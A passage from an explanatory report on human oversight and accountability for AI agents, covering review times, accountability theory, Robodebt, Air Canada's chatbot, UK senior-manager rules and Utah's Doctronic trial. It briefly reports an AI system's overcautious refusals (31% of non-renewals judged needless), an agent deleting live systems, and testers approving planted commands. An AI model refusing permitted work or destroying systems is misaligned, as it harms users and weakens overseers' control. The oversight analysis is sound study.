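3 × 60 × 8 = 1,440

decisions in an eight-hour day. At 240 words a minute, she can read 80 words in 20 seconds. That is enough for the agent's reason but not for three months of bank statements.

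Under the British draft guidance, she meets the conditions on authority and training. She probably fails the one on taking the relevant data into account, and it is doubtful that she really assesses the decision. Her refusals look much like those of the hiring manager who glanced at red candidates, so the lender should treat them as solely automated. The result is probably the same in California, because she has no time to open the information she would need to analyse.

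The EU result depends more on how closely her decisions follow the agent's proposals. If she refuses almost everyone the agent would refuse, a court could well find that the lender draws strongly on those proposals. Under SCHUFA, the score's influence matters even if nobody was careless. The lender would then have to rely on a contract, a law or the applicant's consent, and defend that choice.

Under the AI Act, the agent is high-risk because it assesses creditworthiness, and the time a reviewer spends on its decisions doesn't change that. From December 2027, the lender will need to give the reviewer the support to oversee the agent properly. No article sets a minimum review time, but a reviewer who can't open the evidence will struggle to notice that the agent has misread it.

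The best defence of the 20 seconds is that some questions can be answered quickly. The European Data Protection Supervisor notes that an operator needs less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether the driver has committed an offence. Twenty seconds could be ample if the underwriter only had to check that the name on an application matched the name on a passport, but judging whether the applicant can afford a loan takes longer.

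An average of 20 seconds per file can also hide large differences between files. If she reviews 180 files in an hour, she might spend ten seconds on each of 171 approvals and three and a half minutes on each of nine refusals. The refusals could then involve real human judgment, while the approvals would still be largely automated. Few people contest a loan they wanted, but an applicant who can't afford the repayments may later wish someone had checked the application more carefully.

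A legal minimum of, for example, two minutes a file would be easy to evade, because a reviewer could leave each file open while doing something else. Better evidence of her involvement would be a record of which documents she opened, which proposals she changed and why, and how well she caught errors planted to test her.

In Britain the lender could instead accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. If 5% of applicants contested the result, which is the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal, she could spend 6 minutes and 40 seconds on each of those 72 files in her eight hours, enough to read a good part of each. The lender would no longer have to pretend that she had reviewed the other 1,368. But no human would look at those other files, including those of any applicants whom the agent had wrongly refused and who didn't know they could object.

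## Who answers for an agent's decision

If a court treats the lender's 20-second refusals as automated, the lender knows which legal duties apply. It still has to decide which staff will explain a wrong refusal and what happens to them if they explain it poorly.

### An actor and a forum

People use "accountability" for almost anything good about an organisation, which makes it hard to tell whether an organisation is accountable. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a narrower definition that an outsider can check. It defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a manager, a court, a regulator or an ombudsman.

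When the ombudsman asked about the refused £85 lamp, the retailer was the actor and the ombudsman was the forum. If the retailer had only published the agent's error rate on its website, that would have been transparency rather than accountability, because no particular forum would have examined it. The rule that sends refunds above £200 to a clerk is a control applied in advance, whereas accountability concerns what somebody has already done. Shi and DiFranzo apply Bovens's definition to agents and point out that a log may be evidence in an accountability procedure but isn't the procedure itself.

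Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think explanation and debate are enough. Bovens insists that consequences must at least be possible, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He defines consequences broadly enough to include bad publicity, and he allows someone other than the forum to impose the penalty, because many ombudsmen can only recommend one.

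An AI agent can't be the actor under this definition. It can generate an explanation and answer questions, but it has no money to pay compensation and no job to lose. The retailer could switch it off, but would bear the resulting loss itself.

Being accountable is different from causing the harm, being legally liable or deserving blame. Suppose the developer's February update to the model made the agent stricter about blurred photographs. The update helped cause the refusal. The retailer is probably liable, because it sold the customer the lamp. If both companies tested the update sensibly, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The retailer's head of customer service may still be accountable, even if she had never heard of the update, because she has to answer to the ombudsman.

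### Many hands

She could fairly ask why she should answer for something so many other people contributed to. Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson was writing about governments, but a refund office can have the same problem.

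| Who | What they contributed | Their defence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Updated the model | It never saw the retailer's policy or the photograph |
| The team that configured the agent | Told it to refuse damage "not consistent with transit" | The wording worked well with the earlier model |
| The process manager | Let the agent refuse claims without approval | In tests, 99% of its decisions were right |
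| The reviewer | Viewed the case and left the refusal in place | Had three minutes and a long queue |

All four defences may be true, and the customer is still short of £85.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to choose who answers. It can hold the organisation accountable as a whole, without working out who did what. It can call on the person at the top, who then questions the people below. It can hold any member accountable for everything, which is rarely fair except in a small group such as a cabinet. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is the fairest way but takes the most evidence. The ombudsman would struggle to use this last approach for the lamp, because the log doesn't show who viewed the case.

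Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, accepts that organisations should face penalties but objects to holding only them responsible. Individual members will suffer many of the consequences anyway, and everyone is then either equally to blame or excused. He is also suspicious of leaders who announce that they "accept full responsibility", because doing so often strengthens their own position and ends the inquiry into what everyone else did.

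Thompson first suggests describing the failure more precisely. After an oil spill, it may be impossible to say who caused the environmental harm but possible to say who skipped the usual precautions at the well. Similarly, the retailer may be unable to say who caused its wrong refusals but able to say who decided that nobody would check refusals based on blurred photographs. Even then, the individual faults may seem too small for the harm. Four slightly careless people can cause thousands of wrong refusals because the agent repeats the mistake all day.

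Thompson's second suggestion is to appoint people to monitor how the organisation works and get its defects fixed. If they neglect that job, a later investigator will know whom to question. He admits that this adds still more people, but their duties are clearer. Those duties mustn't conflict. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, one American agency both promoted and regulated offshore drilling. A refund manager whose bonus depends on paying fewer refunds would be a similarly poor choice to oversee the agent's refusals.

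### The responsibility gap

The problem of many hands arises because too many people contributed. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who is responsible at all. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an act only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely between alternatives.
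2. Nobody has that control over some of the things a learning machine does, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict them.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for those things.

With an ordinary machine, Matthias says, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows how candles work, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A lift that learns from the traffic in an office building doesn't fit this arrangement. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that delay, even if it had proved that the lift would eventually minimise overall waiting times.

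One remedy would be for an expert to confirm everything the machine decides and take responsibility for it. Matthias considers this for a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He rejects it because if an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. The refund office has a milder version of this difficulty. Checking all 10,000 requests for three minutes each would take

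10,000 × 3 / 60 = 500 hours

a day, or about 63 clerks.

Matthias's lift keeps changing its own program as it runs, while the model behind a refund agent usually stays the same until the developer updates it. But his second premise requires only that nobody can predict how the agent will treat a particular case, and an agent may treat two descriptions of the same crack differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the argument as a matter of degree: the less direct control people have over a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This version is easier to accept, and it leaves some responsibility with everyone who kept some control.

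The main reply to Matthias is that people are responsible for the choices that made the act possible. Someone decided to use the agent, gave it access to the payment system and set the limits on what it could do alone. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) makes this point about an agent that deletes a company's live systems. People designed its training, defined the permissions that let it delete things and authorised its use. Medsker and Virmani think calling such a system "autonomous" draws attention away from those decisions.

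Thompson's account of what managers should foresee supports this reply, though he wrote about staff. An executive need not have foreseen a particular mistake by a particular subordinate, but some kinds of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. The refund manager can't know that the agent will wrongly refuse a refund for one customer's lamp on 3 March. But with about 95 silent errors a day, the manager knows some of tomorrow's decisions will be wrong and can fairly be asked what the office does to find them.

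The reply is weaker when nobody had reason to expect what went wrong. A manager might test the agent, limit its powers and sample its decisions, and a new kind of error could still get past all three. It would be hard to say what the manager did wrong. Matthias notes that society already accepts some accidents without finding anyone responsible, and shares the cost through taxes and insurance. This works reasonably well for financial losses, but less well for someone who has been called a fraud and wants an apology.

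However, the retailer can still owe the customer an explanation and a correction when nobody deserves blame. An organisation can be accountable without anyone being to blame, as long as some forum can require it to answer. The harder problem is that the reply identifies several people who made choices but doesn't divide the responsibility between them. This brings back the problem of many hands, with the developer and the deployer each pointing to the other's decisions. Medsker and Virmani note that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, so European law will do less to settle such disputes than it might have.

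### The person nearest the failure

When nobody has settled who is responsible for what, the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator takes the blame and protects the technological system.

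One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. But a filter had been clogging for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it.

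Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to accounts that leave out the people who designed the control room, ran the plant and regulated it.

She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, so she alone faced criminal punishment. American accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about their tendency to become complacent. The driver was clearly at fault, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that people are known to do badly.

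Passi and Singh see the same risk for people who use AI agents. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because they could interrupt the agent and it would ask permission before important actions. Passi and Singh think this makes users responsible for the agent without ensuring that they can supervise it.

One way to recognise a crumple zone is to ask whether another competent person would probably have done the same in their place. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved something dangerous. A company that dismissed an employee for approving a similar command would be punishing something most people do, and the replacement would probably do it too. Dismissal would be easier to defend if only ten testers had approved.

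### Nobody who can change the decision

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies describes a different failure, which he calls an accountability sink. An organisation hands a decision to a policy or procedure, and the person affected can't reach anyone able to change the decision. An airline passenger who loses a seat on an overbooked flight can complain to the gate staff, but they didn't write the policy and can't depart from it. The complaint never reaches anyone who could change the policy, so the airline doesn't learn from it.

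An AI agent that closes complaints itself would make this worse. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a service agent can follow policy and still leave people without recourse. The customer may have no reference number for the action and no way to ask for a correction, even if the company has a complete trace of what the agent did.

Customers may shout at a clerk over an agent's refusal that the clerk can't change, and months later the retailer may discipline the same clerk for having viewed the case and done nothing.

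Some inflexibility is worth keeping. A clerk who can't bend the rules can't favour friends, and a rule that applies to everyone saves staff from arguing with the most insistent customers. Inflexibility becomes an accountability sink only if the customer can't reach someone with the power to make an exception or change the rule.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used far simpler software than an AI agent. It compared what people on benefits had reported earning each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person didn't provide payslips or other evidence, the government spread the annual income evenly over the year. It then demanded repayment of any benefits above what someone with that average income was entitled to.

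Suppose a person earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives an income of

26,000 / 26 = A$1,000

for every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. They could then receive a demand to repay benefits to which they had been entitled.

The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement over Australia's Robodebt scheme in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

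Anyone could have predicted the effects of averaging with simple arithmetic, so there was no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that it was inconsistent with the law. The case was closer to the problem of many hands, because one department ran the scheme and another was responsible for the legislation behind it, which made it less clear whose job it was to stop the scheme.

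For the people who received the demands, it was also an accountability sink. The early letters directed them to a website and left out the telephone number of the helpline that dealt with these debts. From 2017, some members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal those rulings and kept the scheme going. The tribunal counted as a forum because it could question the department and overturn a debt, but its rulings at that level were not public, and it had no power over the other several hundred thousand cases.

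In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could not penalise those who had already left, so the main consequence for them was the finding itself, which came almost five years after the government stopped using averaging.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A dispute with Air Canada tested whether a company can blame its software. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Another page on the site said the airline did not give reduced fares after travel, and Air Canada refused his claim.

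In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which deals with small claims, said the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the airline's site was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

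The tribunal ruled this way without learning how the chatbot worked or who had configured it. It held the organisation accountable as a whole, the first of Bovens's four approaches. A company can therefore be liable for its software's mistakes even if no individual is clearly responsible. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts. And the chatbot only gave information, whereas an agent might also have refused the claim. Moffatt had to bring a case to get his money, and few customers would do that to recover the price of a lamp.

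The legal position of companies that supply such software is less settled. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man sued Workday, which supplies screening software, instead of the employers that used it. He said those employers had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday argued that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the discrimination claims proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, making it their agent in the legal sense. In May 2025 the court allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to be told that they could join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated, and its software isn't an AI agent as defined here. But the reasoning could matter to developers of AI agents, since deployers delegate even more to those agents.

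### A named senior manager

British financial regulation tries to avoid the problem of many hands by naming someone in advance. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), each senior manager at a bank or insurer answers for a defined area of the business. *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far*, from PA Consulting, explains that these managers can delegate work and use complex technology, but must be able to show they took reasonable steps to manage the risks. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally only if it proves that those steps fell short.

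Regulators have already used the regime to hold a manager responsible for technology he didn't build. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its main technology supplier properly, and had relied too readily on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. His fine came a long time after the failure, but the regulator did not have to work out which of hundreds of engineers to pursue.

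*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested in May that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a person check each decision. The law firm Burges Salmon also quotes a speech saying that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic".

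There is a good argument for this view even leaving aside the cost of reviewers. A senior manager can lower the agent's limits, pay for more sampling or stop using the agent, while a clerk who approves refunds cannot. Naming the manager therefore assigns responsibility to the person with more control, as Matthias's first premise requires.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) agrees that managers are responsible but has been slower to explain what they must do. In December 2025 Jessica Rusu, a senior FCA official, said the FCA would use the senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), by the software company Aveni, quotes her colleague David Geale as saying that individuals were "on the hook" for harm to consumers through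 AI. It also reports that a parliamentary committee asked the FCA in January 2026 to publish guidance by the end of the year on what it expects from senior managers.

In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a lawyer at the firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week that the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expected. On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

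The Senior Managers Regime may also change. The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned to study AI in retail finance, concluded that the existing framework was a strong foundation but that agents would put the regime under increasing pressure, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). The review also drew attention to how complicated accountability becomes between firms, senior managers, suppliers and model developers, according to lawyers at Freeths. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* notes that the FCA has consulted on whether one senior manager should have a specific responsibility for AI. In October, the Bank of England proposed reducing the number of financial roles that face enhanced checks from regulators.

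The strongest objection is that a named manager can become a crumple zone too. Suppose the retailer makes its head of refunds "accountable for the agent", but the technology department controls the contract with the developer, only an engineer can pause the agent, and there is no budget for checking settled cases. She lacks the authority, time and information that an exception owner needs, and her salary doesn't make up for that. Passi and Singh recommend assigning oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Under the British regime, a manager without these could refuse the role, or at least put the problem in writing, but no such regime covers the head of refunds at an ordinary retailer.

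Personal penalties can also backfire. A manager who fears having to prove she took reasonable steps may hire clerks to approve the agent's decisions because their signatures look like evidence of oversight. If the clerks have 20 seconds for each case, she has protected herself by exposing them to blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

Seniority doesn't guarantee attention either, as with the TD Bank executive who didn't read her reports on unusual cash activity carefully.

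A named senior manager also answers to the regulator, but that doesn't help a customer who wants a decision changed. In a draft report on AI in finance, the Financial Stability Board listed six forms of human oversight, according to Freshfields. They range from approving every decision to high-level command, and include ways for people to contest an outcome. If a lender's agent wrongly refuses someone, that person needs to reach an employee who can open the file and overturn the refusal.

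## Redesigning the human role

A wrongly refused applicant can get help only if the lender has given someone the power and time to provide it. Goldman Sachs launched Apple Card before its disputes system was ready, and the DWP planned from the start to leave half of its alerts unchecked. A deployer can avoid much of this trouble by defining the human role before the agent decides its first case, while changes are still easy to make.

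### Which decisions to hand over

The hypothetical retailer would be handing over several kinds of refund decision. They differ in whether the retailer can undo a mistake, who suffers from it and how soon anyone notices.

| Decision | Can the retailer undo it? | Who loses from an error | When an error shows | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a courier for a replacement | Mostly | The retailer, slightly | Within about a week | Act alone |
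| Pay a claim up to £200 | Rarely | The retailer | Perhaps never | Act alone, with staff checking a sample |
| Refuse a claim up to £200 | Yes | The customer | When the customer objects, if ever | Act alone, with a larger sample and a person who can overturn it |
| Settle a claim above £200 | Depends on the outcome | Either | Often late | Propose an answer |
| Block a customer for suspected fraud | Only partly | The customer, badly | Slowly | Gather evidence for a person to judge |

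Some of these tasks may not need an agent. Reid and colleagues advise deployers to check whether a fixed sequence of steps, with a language model doing some of them, would be enough. The retailer could test such a sequence more easily than an agent, because the steps don't change from case to case.

Several published schemes sort actions in a similar way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has three levels: the agent takes routine, reversible actions alone, notifies the user about medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before any that are risky, costly or irreversible. It also suggests that software could learn the levels from the user's behaviour, so that the agent stops asking about anything the user always approves. This is harmless for web searches, but a clerk in a refund office who approved every request without checking it would gradually give the agent full authority.

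*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which covers code written by agents in regulated industries, requires a person's approval before release even for a change with only an indirect impact, if the change also involves personal data or can't be reversed. The retailer could likewise require a person's approval when the agent proposes to refuse a £20 claim as dishonest, because an accusation of dishonesty is serious even when the sum is small.

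### Limits, defaults and stopping

Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, and not counting good results in one class as evidence for another. After three months of sensible courier choices, the retailer still has no evidence of whether the agent can recognise fraud. Some actions should always need approval, however well the agent does elsewhere.

Jarmak also warns that a review can record a rejection without stopping the action. Software may save the clerk's "no" in one database while the payment system still issues the refund. The retailer can check for this by having a clerk reject a refund to a test account and seeing whether the money arrives anyway.

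Each type of exception needs an owner, a deadline and a default outcome. The retailer might assign claims under £50 with blurred photographs to the next free clerk, and pay them if nobody has reviewed them within two working days. The retailer would then bear the cost of any backlog. A fraudster who learned the rule could submit many claims with blurred photographs, so the retailer would need a daily cap on these automatic payments. Claims above £200 might wait for review, but go to a supervisor after a day. A temporary fraud block could lapse after three days unless a person confirms it.

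The retailer should also decide what to record before it signs a contract with the developer, because some of the evidence may be stored on the developer's computers. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers insist on access to records of incidents, independent review and a clear procedure for reporting failures. The retailer is in a better position to ask for these before it has paid than months later, when it needs the records.

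Someone on every shift has to be able to pause the agent and know when to do it. If staff check 60 settled cases a day and the usual error rate is 1%, they would find four or more errors by chance on only about one day in 300. Four errors in a day would therefore be a reasonable trigger for pausing the affected class of decisions while somebody investigates.

Returning to manual work is harder than it sounds. If the office now has five reviewers who each clear 20 cases an hour, they can handle at most

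5 × 20 × 8 = 800

of the 10,000 requests that arrive each day. The clerks who used to do the rest have gone. A more realistic fallback is the old rule-based system, which could pay the plain claims and hold the others while staff work on the most urgent. It will help only if the retailer has kept it running and updated its rules, which is an easy expense to cut in a quiet year.

### Six controls from the Gradient Institute

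Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote their August report for the Australian government. It lists controls for overseers who have too much to review or can't follow what the agents did. The report cites research on why reviewers fail, but no trials of these controls. Any support for them comes from other sources and varies a good deal.

**Capacity limits** address overload. For each level of risk, the deployer limits a reviewer's workload to what they can sustain in a given period. It tracks measures such as the age of the queue, the time spent on each case and the share of seeded errors caught. If the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing offices with and without such a limit. The queue formula supports having one to control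 waiting times. For accuracy, the best evidence is that Anthropic's testers refused less often as a session went on, but that doesn't show where the limit should be.

**Risk tiers** stop harmless cases from using up reviewers' attention. Automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review actions that are novel, irreversible or high-impact, and those the agent is unsure about. The evidence for risk tiers comes from simulations, including Turan's model of a tiring reviewer, and from expert judgement. Wrong information can also put a case in the wrong tier. If an agent rates its own confidence as high when it is mistaken, no one will review the mistake.

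The evidence is better for **seeded errors**, at least as a way of measuring whether reviewers approve outputs without judging them. Besides Anthropic's experiment, *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They changed their own ratings only slightly more often for planted errors (21%) than for correct outputs (17%). So a retailer should record both whether the clerk doubted the refund and whether the clerk stopped it.

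Measuring the catch rate does not by itself improve it. The closest evidence that feedback helps comes from the coding experiment, where participants fixed more silent defects after seeing their earlier results, though practice may explain part of the gain. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed seeded errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could turn into a performance score. Clerks who fear the score may start refusing anything that looks like a test.

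The fourth control is **authority to stop or roll back** an agent's work, for reviewers who see a problem but can't do anything about it. Reid and colleagues include pausing a workflow, taking away the agent's tools, reversing actions it has prepared but not completed, and forcing a return to manual work. The argument for this control rests on cases rather than trials. At Knight Capital, for example, technology staff had no clear guidance on disconnecting a faulty system. Reviewers also need the agent's actions to be reversible. Jarmak describes a database incident in which whatever could destroy the original data could also reach the recovery data, so the retailer should keep its backups where the agent has no access. A short delay before each refund leaves the bank would give staff time to cancel it.

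**Reconstruction tests** address work that nobody can follow afterwards. Managers pick finished cases and ask reviewers what happened, why, on what evidence, and where a person could have stepped in. They measure how accurate the answers are, how long they take, which handoffs between agents the reviewers missed and how confident the reviewers felt. The approach is sensible, but it rests on expert judgement alone. It also requires a reliable account of each case to check the answers against, which the retailer may lack for exactly the cases that are hardest to follow. Staged cases would provide that account.

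Finally, Reid and colleagues suggest **reserving some decisions for people**, to keep them engaged and preserve the skills that oversight requires. These decisions also supply fresh examples for training AI systems. No trial has tested what share of decisions is enough. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that reserving only some will preserve skills, because its doctors' detection rate fell while they were still doing some examinations without AI. But that study has serious weaknesses, and a clerk who never decides an ordinary refund can hardly be better prepared to oversee refunds than one who decides a few every day.

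If clerks audit settled refunds by deciding them again without seeing the agent's answers, they also get practice on ordinary cases in the same three minutes. When people review an agent's recommendations, too, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that they record their own view before seeing the agent's, so that it doesn't sway them.

### What the reviewing costs

Suppose a reviewer in the refund office clears 20 cases an hour, works eight hours and is busy 80% of the time, which keeps waits short. That reviewer handles

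20 × 8 × 0.8 = 128

cases a day. The office has 500 exceptions, and a random audit of 299 settled cases gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error if 1% are wrong. The last column of the table assumes that cases take as long as they did when each clerk handled 100 a day, again with a fifth of the day left free.

| Daily work | Cases a day | Reviewers at 20 an hour | Reviewers at the old pace |
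|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions only | 500 | 4 | 7 |
| Exceptions and a full audit every day | 799 | 7 | 10 |
| Exceptions and one audit spread over five days | 560 | 5 | 7 |

Spreading the audit saves two reviewers at the faster pace, but staff find rare errors later. With 60 checks a day, the daily chance of finding at least one wrong case is about 45%, and the cumulative chance reaches 95% only after a whole week. In that week the agent makes 475 silent errors instead of 95. Staff would still notice a sudden, serious fault quickly. If a change to the model made 10% of decisions wrong, the first day's 60 cases would contain about six errors instead of the usual none or one.

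Four reviewers could do the audits without extra staff, because about a fifth of their time is free. They keep that time free so that customers don't wait long for their exceptions to be reviewed. Audits can wait, so a reviewer could start one in a quiet spell and put it aside when an exception arrives. At full stretch the four can clear 640 cases a day, which is enough for all 560. But audits would be the first thing dropped in a busy week, which may be when the agent is doing badly, and the reviewers would also lose their only rest.

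Before automation, the retailer needed 100 clerks, so a business case with four reviewers claims to save the work of 96 people. A full daily audit would reduce that to 93, and a weekly one to 95. The daily audit would use up only about 3% of the claimed saving, but it would increase the review team from four to seven, or by 75%. A head of refunds defending next year's budget will see the 75% increase, because the 96 salaries disappeared from the accounts long ago. The retailer would be wise to fix the audit budget as a share of the saving when it approves the agent.

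The retailer will save less than 93 people's work, because it also has to pay for the model, the engineers who keep the records usable, and staff to hear appeals. If it reserves 1% of all requests for people, they will have another 100 cases a day to review, which will take most of another reviewer's time.

### A staged handover in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a renewal costs $4 and the service covers about 190 medicines. The state set aside some of its rules for the trial, and the contract reduces doctors' review in stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a doctor to approve every renewal for the first 250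 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal afterwards. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer a doubtful renewal back to one. The plan specifies what the company will measure at each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the system. But it doesn't set a score the system must reach before the company reduces human review, so review tapers off after a certain number of patients, whatever the results.

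Accounts of the plan differ on how many renewals the company must review in advance. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 in each category of medicine. The agreement lists at least nine classes of medicine, so if those are the categories, the total would be at least 2,250 instead of 250. The stricter version fits Jarmak's advice better, because success with allergy tablets is poor evidence about heart medicines.

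The handover has gone slowly. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found the trial still in its first stage after seven months. In the first five, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctors thought that 31% of the cases it didn't renew were overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that comes to

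- 720 recommended renewals, of which the first doctor questioned about 65;
- 280 requests passed to a doctor, about 87 of them unnecessarily.

Agreement rose to 97% when a second doctor looked at the questioned renewals, but this generous measure counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. The doctors worked for Doctronic. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they would have had trouble noticing anything it failed to ask about. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found nothing in the public materials showing that the system can see patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes.

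Later figures from the radio station KUER, cited by Nonalgorithmic, cover January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, and in 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefits yet. So far, Utah has carried out the careful first stage but has not shown how much work the later stages would save.

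The trial also shows why a deployer should settle in advance who can stop an agent. In the spring, the state's Medical Licensing Board called for an immediate suspension. State offices declined on the grounds that doctors were still involved in every decision, according to KPCW's *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program using AI* (2026). Under the agreement, the policy office or the company can end the trial at any time and for any reason, but the board had to make its request by letter. The board said it had learned of the partnership only once the system was live. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

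Clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, as Doctronic's proposal notes, so the AI is often not replacing a careful appointment. A trial that compared the AI with these ordinary renewals, using the same planted errors for both, would be more informative than the agreement rates.

### When people approve every action

If the retailer had clerks approve all 10,000 decisions, it would need 79 reviewers at 128 cases each, and would save the work of 21 clerks instead of 96. It might accept the smaller saving if the approvals made refunds much more accurate, but with a good agent they could easily make them less accurate.

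Of the 9,500 cases the agent now settles, 95 are wrong and 9,405 are right. Suppose the clerks did as well as the experts in *EduPanel*. They would catch 44% of the errors, or about 42, and object to 10% of the correct decisions, or about 940. If each objection reversed the decision, the office would go from 95 errors a day to nearly 1,000. Using the earlier symbols, where *b* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions the reviewer refuses and *f* the share of right ones, review reduces the number of errors only if

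*b* × *c* > (1 − *b*) × *f*

With *b* at 1% and *c* at 44%, *f* must be below about 0.44%. Judging a refund may be easier than judging a teaching video, and a clerk can ask for more evidence instead of reversing a decision. But this limit on *f* gets harder to meet as the agent improves, because more of the decisions the clerk sees are correct.

Having a person approve every decision is defensible when there are few decisions, a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, and the approver knows something the agent doesn't. It also makes sense for a new agent's first few hundred cases, as in Utah, when nobody yet knows what *b* is. The sum above counts all errors equally, but one wrongly approved heart medicine may matter more than many needless delays.

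### When people handle only the exceptions

Some software companies have moved from approving every action to running automated checks first. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three that use the classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer had begun building his own version, which approved the routine 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person. He now uses Anthropic's classifier for all his coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. One of his agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes.

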